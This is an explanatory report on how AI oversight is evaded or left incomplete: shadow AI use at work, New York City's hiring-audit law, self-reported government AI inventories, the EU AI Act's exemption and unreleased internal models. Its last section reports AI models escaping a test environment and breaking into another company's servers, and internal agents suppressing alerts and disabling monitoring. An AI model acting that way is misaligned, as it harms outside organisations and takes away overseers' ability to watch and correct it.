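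Verizon did publish something closer to a measure of hidden use. Among people who used AI on work devices, 67% did so through accounts that did not belong to their employer. The year before, as IT Brew reported, that share was 72%. Multiplying these shares by the number of regular users gives a rough picture of the change:

| Share of all employees | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI users | 15% | 45% |
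| …through a non-corporate account | 11% | 30% |
| …through a corporate account | 4% | 15% |

The share of users with personal accounts fell slightly, but there were so many more users that the number of people involved almost tripled. Corporate accounts grew a little faster without replacing personal ones, which fits what the Australian managers described. (The calculation assumes that the 67% applies to regular users in particular.)

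The 30% could overstate hidden use, because some employers allow staff to use free chatbots, or understate it, because monitoring software on work computers does not cover personal phones. Bello and Hastings describe an employee of an American community bank who used a personal device and account in 2026 to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. Data from work devices alone would not have shown the upload, which the bank considered serious enough to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

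Other companies' network data have the same gap. In announcing its *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), Akamai claimed that nearly half of AI use in companies bypasses corporate security. Harmonic Security said that close to three quarters of companies' ChatGPT use was on personal accounts. Both figures are shares of activity, and a few heavy users can account for much of that activity, so neither figure gives the share of workers who hide their AI use.

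Verizon also counted alerts from software that looks for sensitive data leaving a company. Uploads to unauthorised AI services were the third most common kind of non-malicious incident involving staff, and their share had grown fourfold in a year. Staff most often uploaded source code. These alerts are better evidence of risk than a count of users because they record what people upload. But all kinds of AI use were growing quickly over the same period, so the alerts would probably have increased whether or not employers had introduced reviews.

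### Whether bans make people hide

In the Melbourne survey, rule-breaking was most common among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by those whose employer had a policy guiding its use (56%) and those whose employer had no policy (33%). The researchers conclude that outright bans may be ineffective.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out employees who obeyed the ban by not using AI. Suppose two companies have 100 staff each. In the company with a ban, 30 people use AI and 67% of them (20 people) break the rules. In the company with no policy, 75 people use AI and 33% of them (25 people) do something similar. Fewer people do this in the company with the ban, even though they are a higher percentage of its AI users. The numbers of users are invented, but a rule may have stopped some people in the survey from using AI. Of the employees who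 never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees, compared with the 6% who said that their employer had a ban.

A ban also creates more rules to break, and employers may impose one because staff have already misused AI. According to Bello and Hastings, three Samsung engineers entered confidential material, including semiconductor source code, into ChatGPT within about twenty days of the company allowing it. Samsung then banned such tools in 2023. Someone who saw a survey recording both the ban and the leaks at such a company might wrongly conclude that the ban caused the leaks.

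Bello and Hastings's finding that a ban barely lowers risk cannot settle the question, because it follows from their assumptions. They give each organisation a "gap", meaning the share of recognised AI safeguards that the employer cannot enforce on personal accounts. The formula is

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × n/7)

where n is the number of control families in use, out of seven. The 0.77 comes largely from an assumption that only a quarter of the safeguards' coverage survives when employees own the accounts. With a ban on paper, n is zero and the gap stays at 0.77. With all seven families in use, it falls to 0.08.

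Bello and Hastings varied the assumed quarter from 15% to 40%, and the gap always shrank as an organisation added controls. They acknowledge that the formula guarantees this. The model also has no equivalent of the bans many employers impose, which include blocking AI websites. If a ban came with a web filter, which is one of the seven families, the formula would give a gap of 0.67. None of these values depends on how employees respond, so the model cannot show whether a ban makes anyone hide their AI use.

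Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT provides something closer to an experiment. The country's data protection authority imposed it at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and it ended later that month after OpenAI responded. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked for signs that people got round the block. They compared what happened in Italy with an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what would have happened without it.

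Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above the estimate on the first working day, on a scale standardised for each country. Over the working week the difference averaged 21 points. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Ordinary use hardly changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for a website to recognise and refuse, was about 9% higher.

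Kreitmeir and Raschky call this evidence tentative. Someone who searches for a private network may never install one, and the data do not show how many of ChatGPT's Italian users got round the block. Many companies forbid private networks and Tor on their equipment, so Kreitmeir and Raschky think people may have used them mainly on their own devices at home. Employers would have found ChatGPT use harder to see there than in the office.

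The main part of their study examines the block's effect on work rather than how people evaded it. It uses data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and follows more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after. The block had no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of Italian users' output, although they resolved fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced users became somewhat more productive for a couple of days.

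An earlier version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by around half in the first two working days. It had a much smaller sample and relied on one measure, the release of finished software. The 2024 paper supersedes it, so the halving should not be treated as a finding.

Italy's block also differed from an employer's ban in a way that made evasion more attractive. It was aimed at OpenAI, so users who got round it had little to fear, and the penalty F in the choice model was close to zero. A doctor who ignores a hospital's ban can be disciplined, and would have to weigh that risk against the chatbot's value. However, Italians who wanted help with code could still use GitHub Copilot, which made giving up ChatGPT easier.

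The Australian interviews give mixed evidence on whether blocking AI tools prevents hidden use. The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked public AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular, and its interviewee gave the block as the reason. But interviewees elsewhere warned that a block sends people to their own phones. One pointed out that staff can photograph a screen, and another that on personal devices "we can't see it at all". A manager who imposed a block would struggle to tell whether it had stopped hidden use or moved it onto phones. Partly for this reason, most of the organisations preferred to monitor AI use and talk to staff about it. The only system that all the organisations blocked was the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, on government advice.

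### Approved tools with unassessed uses

Samsung's engineers had permission to use ChatGPT, but nobody had considered whether they should give it source code. Reviewers usually approve a tool for a particular purpose, and the approval can remain in place after people start using the tool for something else.

Interviewees in the CSIRO study complained that suppliers switched on AI features in software their organisations already used. One had found the references to AI in the small print. Curious staff would then try a new feature for a couple of days before the security team knew much about it. Other interviewees objected that suppliers replaced the underlying model whenever they liked, without disclosing which one was running.

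Suppose the hospital's scheduling vendor adds a feature that predicts which patients will miss an operation, and staff start to overbook the slots of patients it flags. The committee approved the product when it only arranged rooms and times. The product is still on the committee's list of approved AI, but it now affects which patients have to wait.

Employees can also find new uses for a tool that has not changed. One interviewee described staff using approved software on data they had permission to open, but "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". Another described AI revealing a colleague's salary without anyone breaking an access rule. Access controls limit which files a person can open, but they were not designed for an assistant that can infer a salary from files the person is allowed to read.

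Unapproved AI tools can also run inside an approved browser. Verizon found that, in the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions. These extensions often collect what the user is looking at, so they can read confidential internal pages even in a browser supplied by the IT department.

A strict review may encourage unreviewed uses of approved tools. Applying for a new tool carries a burden c, while an extra use of an approved tool carries none unless someone checks. A doctor who expects a long wait for a diagnostic tool could instead ask the chatbot that the hospital approved for drafting letters. This would be displacement, even though the chatbot is on the approved list. Surveys like BlackFog's would miss it because they ask about unsanctioned tools, and none of the studies above measures how often it happens.

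Hospital staff have long used approved technology in unapproved ways. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied a safety system in which nurses scan a patient's wristband and then the medicine, so that a computer can check the patient, drug, dose, route and time. The researchers shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff and leaders at five, sat in on meetings and analysed records of nurses overriding the system.

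They found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, doorjambs or their belt rings so they could scan without going to the bedside. Others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them on one cart. The researchers also identified 31 types of cause, including torn labels, chewed or soaked wristbands, flat batteries, weak wireless signals and emergencies. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines they charted.

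The system logs overrides, so a manager can count them. But scanning a barcode on a doorjamb produces the same entry as scanning a wristband, so the log shows a check that nobody carried out. This is worse than a missing record because it gives false reassurance. If the barcode belongs to the wrong patient, the computer may even confirm a mistake.

The study does not show that barcode systems made hospitals more dangerous. The researchers listed errors that the workarounds could cause, but did not count how many occurred or compare them with the errors that scanning prevented. Most of the causes they found for the workarounds were faults in equipment or workflow, which a hospital can fix.

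People who work around rules can still take care to limit the risk. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational about why people did not follow its security rules. Earlier research had mostly treated compliance as a choice between obeying and not obeying. The researchers found a third response, which they called "shadow security". Employees who cared about security but thought they could not follow the official policy and still do their jobs made up their own precautions.

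The security department usually does not know about these precautions, which may be weaker than the official rules would be if everyone followed them. Kirlappos and colleagues still advise organisations to study the precautions rather than eliminate them, because they show which rules are unworkable and what staff are willing to do instead.

The Swedish physician who removed identifying details before using a chatbot took a precaution of this kind. No hospital had checked whether that was enough to protect the patients, but it was probably better than entering the full record. In the worked example, concealment made each hidden use more harmful. Private precautions like this one would reduce that harm, though a doctor working alone may overlook a detail that makes a patient recognisable.

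### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to compare hidden AI use before and after an employer introduced a review. The CSIRO researchers interviewed each organisation at one point in time. The Melbourne survey covered rule-breaking under different policies but did not follow workplaces as their policies changed. Verizon's figures cover two years but do not separate companies that introduced a review from those that did not. Bello and Hastings suggest studies that would track organisations as they add controls, but did not carry them out.

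A large employer could run such a study without much difficulty by introducing the review in some randomly chosen departments several months before the others, and measuring hidden use in all of them before and after. If hidden use rose from 30% to 45% of staff in the departments with a review, and from 30% to 40% in the others, the review would appear to have caused a 15-point rise in a simple before-and-after comparison, but only 5 of those points would be displacement.

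The measurements would have to include use on personal phones, which means asking staff about it. Staff might answer less honestly once a review had started, and hidden use would then seem to fall where it was most likely to rise. Survey researchers partly solve this problem by giving each person a list of statements and asking only how many are true. They add the sensitive statement to a random half of the lists. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of how common the behaviour is, without anyone having to admit to it.

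Even then, the employer would know only how many people hid their use of AI. To learn whether risk had moved, it would also need to ask what they used it for and what information they entered, because the count would not change if a doctor switched from asking a private chatbot about research papers to asking it about patients.

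## Systems whose owners decide the rules do not apply

Many rules let the owner of an AI system judge whether they apply, so a company can use a system openly, even in good faith, and still avoid a review by deciding that the rule does not cover it. The best-studied example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

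### The bias audit and the impact ratio

An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants for a job or promotion must hire an independent auditor to examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

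Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, illustrate the auditor's calculation with a job for which 100 men and 100 women apply. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can mislead, because an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could have a large disparity at its own cut-off and none at the median.

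American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and might have attracted attention. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

Auditors can calculate the ratios only for applicants whose sex or race they know, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose another 20 people applied for the job without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1. Allowing for missing applicants in this way, the researchers found that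 70% of the published ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group, and under a milder assumption the figure was 28%.

### One tool, two sets of duties

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does at least one of the following:

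- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

Suppose two employers buy the same tool, which scores applicants out of 100. The first weights the score at 40% in its decisions, an interview at 30% and a work test at 30%. The second weights the score at 30%, and the interview and test at 35% each. Neither lets the score overrule anything. The first employer needs an audit and the second does not, although an applicant would get the same score from both. The first could escape the duty by cutting the score's weight to 33% and raising the interview's to 37%.

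Few managers give explicit percentage weights to the factors in a hiring decision, so whether New York City's AI bias audit law applies may depend on how an employer describes its own process. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, treats this as a lawful loophole in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law*. The firm writes that as long as managers play the predominant role, employers "can properly note that they are not covered".

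If an employer changes only how it describes the tool, the tool causes as much harm as before, so the law has neither reduced that harm nor displaced it. If the employer does rely more on interviews, some influence passes from software that an auditor would have examined to interviewers whom nobody audits. This could leave applicants better or worse off.

The law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. This is the "giving up" option in the choice model. It eliminates the software's bias, but discrimination in hiring could still rise if the people who replace the software are more biased. The law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so there are no figures to compare with the software's.

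### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a job applicant would for the documents that the law requires. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The sample came mostly from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse jobs.

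The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

Nobody knows how many of those 267 employers used a covered tool, so the missing audits do not show that 95% of them broke the law. If 28 used one, half of those complied with the duty to publish an audit. If 140 did, only a tenth complied. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report means a breach or a system that the law does not cover. The term describes what the public knows, and an employer in this position may be fully compliant.

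They list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The right-hand column applies the law's requirements to each.

| Why a document may be missing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It uses a tool and does not know about the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
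| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It sends notices to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the document somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the law requires a conspicuous place |

The researchers also sent the employers a survey, which 26 completed. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. An employer that had knowingly broken the law would have had little reason to reply, so the answers cannot show how often the exemption claims were justified.

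A few employers seem to have misunderstood the test. Their websites told candidates that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law also covers a tool that carries more weight than any other factor. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered at all. Some published audits may therefore come from employers that did not have to produce them, which also makes the count harder to interpret.

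In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants. The gap between 2% and 98% does not measure evasion, because such software does not always score or rank applicants and a company may have no covered jobs in New York.

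Even an employer that has published an audit can later stop publishing them. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law forbids using a tool more than a year after its last audit. The other employers might have stopped using the tool, decided that the law did not cover it after all, or failed to renew the audit. Some employers also replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

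### Reasons to keep an audit private

The published reports that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Nearly all the tools may have treated groups similarly. But in a companion study, auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results.

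Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer when they asked.

An employer has a legal reason to withhold a bad result, because Local Law 144 makes it publish the kind of figures that a plaintiff or federal regulator would use to argue discrimination. No federal agency had promised to protect employers that disclosed such figures under a local law. Even a ratio above 0.8 does not rule out a lawsuit.

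The penalty for silence is modest by comparison. At $1,500 a day, a single violation that lasts a year costs $547,500. The total could be higher, because the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or vacancy. But when Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaint to the city under the law. If the chance of punishment were 1%, the expected penalty for a year would be about $5,500. In the choice model, the risk of a lawsuit raises c, the cost of going through review, and weak enforcement lowers pF, the expected cost of avoiding review.

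The later collection of audits suggests that selective publication is less complete than it seemed, since many employers evidently do publish unfavourable figures. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their 116 audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, because a single low ratio puts a whole audit in the 53%. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each, so their nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine reports. The withheld audits might still be worse than the published ones, but outsiders cannot compare the two.

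A published audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a report may cover few or none of the employer's own applicants. Auditors can also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which is why a fifth of the ratios in the earlier study were missing, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

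### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

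Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these issues concerned the quality and independence of the bias audits, their data and methods, and how employers had published them. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits. The city's staff did not use the official workbook for checking compliance or consult the city's technology office, though they could have done both.

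All 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published an audit. The gap between one and 17 therefore shows that the city checked declared tools badly. Neither the city's nor the Comptroller's review of these companies covered employers that had wrongly decided they had nothing to declare, so the reviews cannot show how many there were.

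The city relied mainly on complaints to find the others. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 information line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help only partly, because applicants often cannot tell that a tool was used, let alone how much weight its score carried.

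The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under null compliance, it would see none whether employers were obeying the law or ignoring it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding breaches without them, or to fully examine the potential problems the Comptroller had identified. Its main reason for relying on complaints was a lack of resources.

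Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's audit concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city can start looking for undeclared tools without a new law.

Enforcement may become tougher. The department has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November advice to clients, names algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

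These are signs of intent, and little enforcement preceded them. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in June 2025, and the Comptroller's audit described such actions as rare. A stricter department would raise the expected penalty for employers that publish defective audits, because it can find those audits on their websites. For employers that publish nothing, the expected penalty will rise only if the department also finds a way to question their claim to be exempt.

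Wright and colleagues suggest instead that the definition cover any system that turns information about applicants into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. The two employers in the example above would then have the same duties. They also recommend that employers send their audits to a public repository in a standard format, which would at least let people find them.

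### Registers that public agencies fill in themselves

Government agencies make similar judgements about their own AI. Many must list their systems in a public register, but the agency that owns a system usually decides whether it counts as AI and how risky it is.

New York City's agencies report their own AI tools each year. The State Comptroller criticised the city's oversight of AI in 2023 and followed up in August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had carried out each of the three earlier recommendations only in part, and still had no finished requirements for approving AI tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the auditors were also concerned that the city relied on this self-reporting and that some risk assessments were voluntary.

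The city pointed out that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may have become better at reporting, may have been using more AI, or both. In 2025 the Comptroller had also audited New York State's own agencies, and Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes a similar call for more training, guidance and oversight.

An agency can honestly say that it does not use AI and still leave a gap in a register. In 2023 the city's Buildings Department told auditors that it had no AI policy because it did not use AI. But The Forum, a local newspaper, reported that the department let the inspectors who check the fronts of tall buildings use AI to look for defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection the rules required. The inspectors did not have to say whether they had used it. The department did not operate these tools itself,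 but they could affect whether someone noticed loose masonry.

The US federal government has a much larger register. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of 20 agencies' lists for 2022. Two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the latest edition from the government's data, counts 3,611 systems at 41 agencies in 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact".

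If a system is labelled high-impact, the agency must also test it before use, assess and monitor its effects, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. The label applies if the system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Government policy presumes that some uses, including medical devices and biometric identification, are high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular system does not meet the definition. They did this for 110 systems in 2025, or about one for every four that they classed as high-impact.

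The results differ greatly between agencies:

| Agency | Systems reported | Classed as high-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA's low figure is unsurprising for an agency that mostly does science and engineering. The health department's is harder to explain, because effects on human health are one of the reasons for labelling a system high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, health officials had presumed that 13 further systems were high-impact and then decided they were not.

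One of these systems extracts information about parents separated from their migrant children. The department labelled it "safety-impacting" in 2024. A year later it said that the system only picks out data from scanned notices and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. This may be correct. If staff check every notice and use the software only to search them, an error should do little damage. But if staff rely on the software to tell them which notices lack required information, an error could delay the search for a parent. The department's published explanation was too short for an outsider to tell how staff use the software.

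A second case involves reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 the department listed an AI tool that would help with a backlog of these reports and recommend which to deal with first. A similar entry in the 2025 list, under another name, mentions extracting data but not setting priorities. The department may have removed the riskier function, in which case the lower classification reflects a real improvement, or it may have changed only the description. FedScoop says it is unclear whether the department misclassified anything, and the department did not answer its questions.

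A high-impact label does not guarantee that the safeguards exist. For 318 of the 445 systems with the label, the inventory has no entry on whether the agency tested the system before use, and agencies report an established appeal process for only 16. Agencies may have safeguards they did not report, and the 2025 inventory predates the April 2026 deadline for meeting the requirements. The inventory cannot yet show how much safety is lost when an agency wrongly withholds the label, because that depends on what the agency would have done if it had applied the label.

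Classification can also affect what the public sees. Under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report certain listed uses through a form, but must describe a system individually if it is high-impact. If an agency wrongly classifies a system with one of those uses as not high-impact, the public inventory may omit its description.

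This evidence does not show how many systems owners have wrongly left out, in New York or in the federal government. The missing audits, the 23 employers that said they were exempt and the 110 reclassified federal systems may reflect correct or incorrect decisions. To find the share that were wrong, someone would have to inspect a sample of these systems and see how people use them. If every employer had to declare whether it used a hiring tool, the declarations would show which employers claim to be outside the law, but not whether those claims are true.

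### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The definition that Wright and colleagues recommend for New York resembles the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, education, credit and policing. But Article 6(3) of the Act lets the provider, usually the company that develops the system, decide that a listed system is not high-risk after all. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must meet at least one of four conditions:

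- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a document.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

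The first condition resembles the American health department's argument that its software only extracts data from notices. Here too, the provider has to judge how much a system influences the decisions that follow.

The Act has a safeguard that Local Law 144 lacks. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's likely performance at work. The applicant-scoring tool in the earlier example would therefore almost certainly be high-risk whether its score counted for 40% or 30%. A program that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify for the exemption.

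As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning before it sells the system, show the documentation to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. An authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Registration partly solves the problem of null compliance, because outsiders can see that a system exists and that its provider considers it exempt. But it does not reveal systems that providers believe fall outside the list of high-risk uses altogether, since those providers have no exemption to claim.

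Before these rules had been tested, the EU postponed the high-risk requirements for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (datenrecht.ch, *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, 2026). It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. As of December 2026, a recruitment company therefore does not yet need the exemption to avoid those requirements.

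In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempt systems, which would have left the provider's reasoning in its own files unless an authority asked for it. The final law also changes the registration rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), so the 2024 version of the duty may no longer apply unchanged.

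The Commission has also drafted guidelines on classifying systems under Article 6. They appeared at about the same time as the final text, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Clear examples could reduce honest mistakes, especially about where preparatory work ends and influence over a decision begins. But a provider that wants to stay outside the rules could use the same examples to choose how it describes its product. An authority would then have to compare that description with what customers do with the system.

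## Internal use, suppliers and thresholds that reviews do not cover

A company that claims an exemption has to take a position on what its system does. It can avoid doing so if a rule applies only at release, only to the firm that signed the contract, or only above a certain size. Activity outside such a rule may be open and lawful, and the people responsible may never have thought about the review.

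### Models that never reach release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A model used only in-house has no release date, so the government may never see it.

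Developers rely on unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff "heavily" used one, Model 2, for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release the model and said it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use. On that account, Model 2 would have stayed in-house with or without the framework.

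A model can also harm outsiders before anyone releases it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a test environment that should have kept them off the open internet. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Government access to the models 30 days before release could easily have come after the break-in.

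More companies may keep their best models to themselves. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

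Withholding a model prevents some harm, because criminals cannot buy it and misuse it. But the company's own staff and software agents keep using it, and outside researchers cannot find its faults. The people Mills interviewed gave fear of the models, not a wish to avoid the government's framework, as the reason for withholding them. If a lab withheld a model out of fear, oversight would not have displaced the remaining risk.

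The framework could still shift a little risk into internal use. If a developer delays a release by 30 days to give the government access, its staff may use the model for 30 more days before release.

### Which laws reach internal use

| Rule | What brings a model under it | How far it reaches internal use |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of June 2026 | A planned release by a developer that takes part | Only if a release follows |
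| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers report on the risks, but few incidents count |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Offering the model on the EU market | Unclear if the developer never offers it |
| California's public nuisance law | Conduct that endangers the public | Possibly, through a lawsuit |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of a model. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

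The duty to report incidents is narrower. For example, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Anthropic and OpenAI blame different parts of the law. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the incident was not covered because the law relied on the compute threshold alone, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Neither change would have been enough without a broader definition of an incident, because the current definition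 does not count a break-in that injures nobody as a loss of control.

OpenAI's request includes a new definition under which developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not problems confined to the developer's own systems. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone (2026) recounts in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. As described, this put no other organisation's data at risk. For this kind of problem, OpenAI asked for stronger security requirements throughout a model's development.

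California's attorney general is meanwhile trying to apply a much older kind of law, public nuisance, to internal models. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, he alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major lab has identified. If the state wins, developers could be liable for what a model does before release, even if SB 53 doesn't cover it. But a court can step in only once someone knows about the danger, and often only the company knows about dangers in models it keeps private.

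New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's approach inspired both laws. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover and how to handle incident reports as decisions that will affect how well California's approach works.

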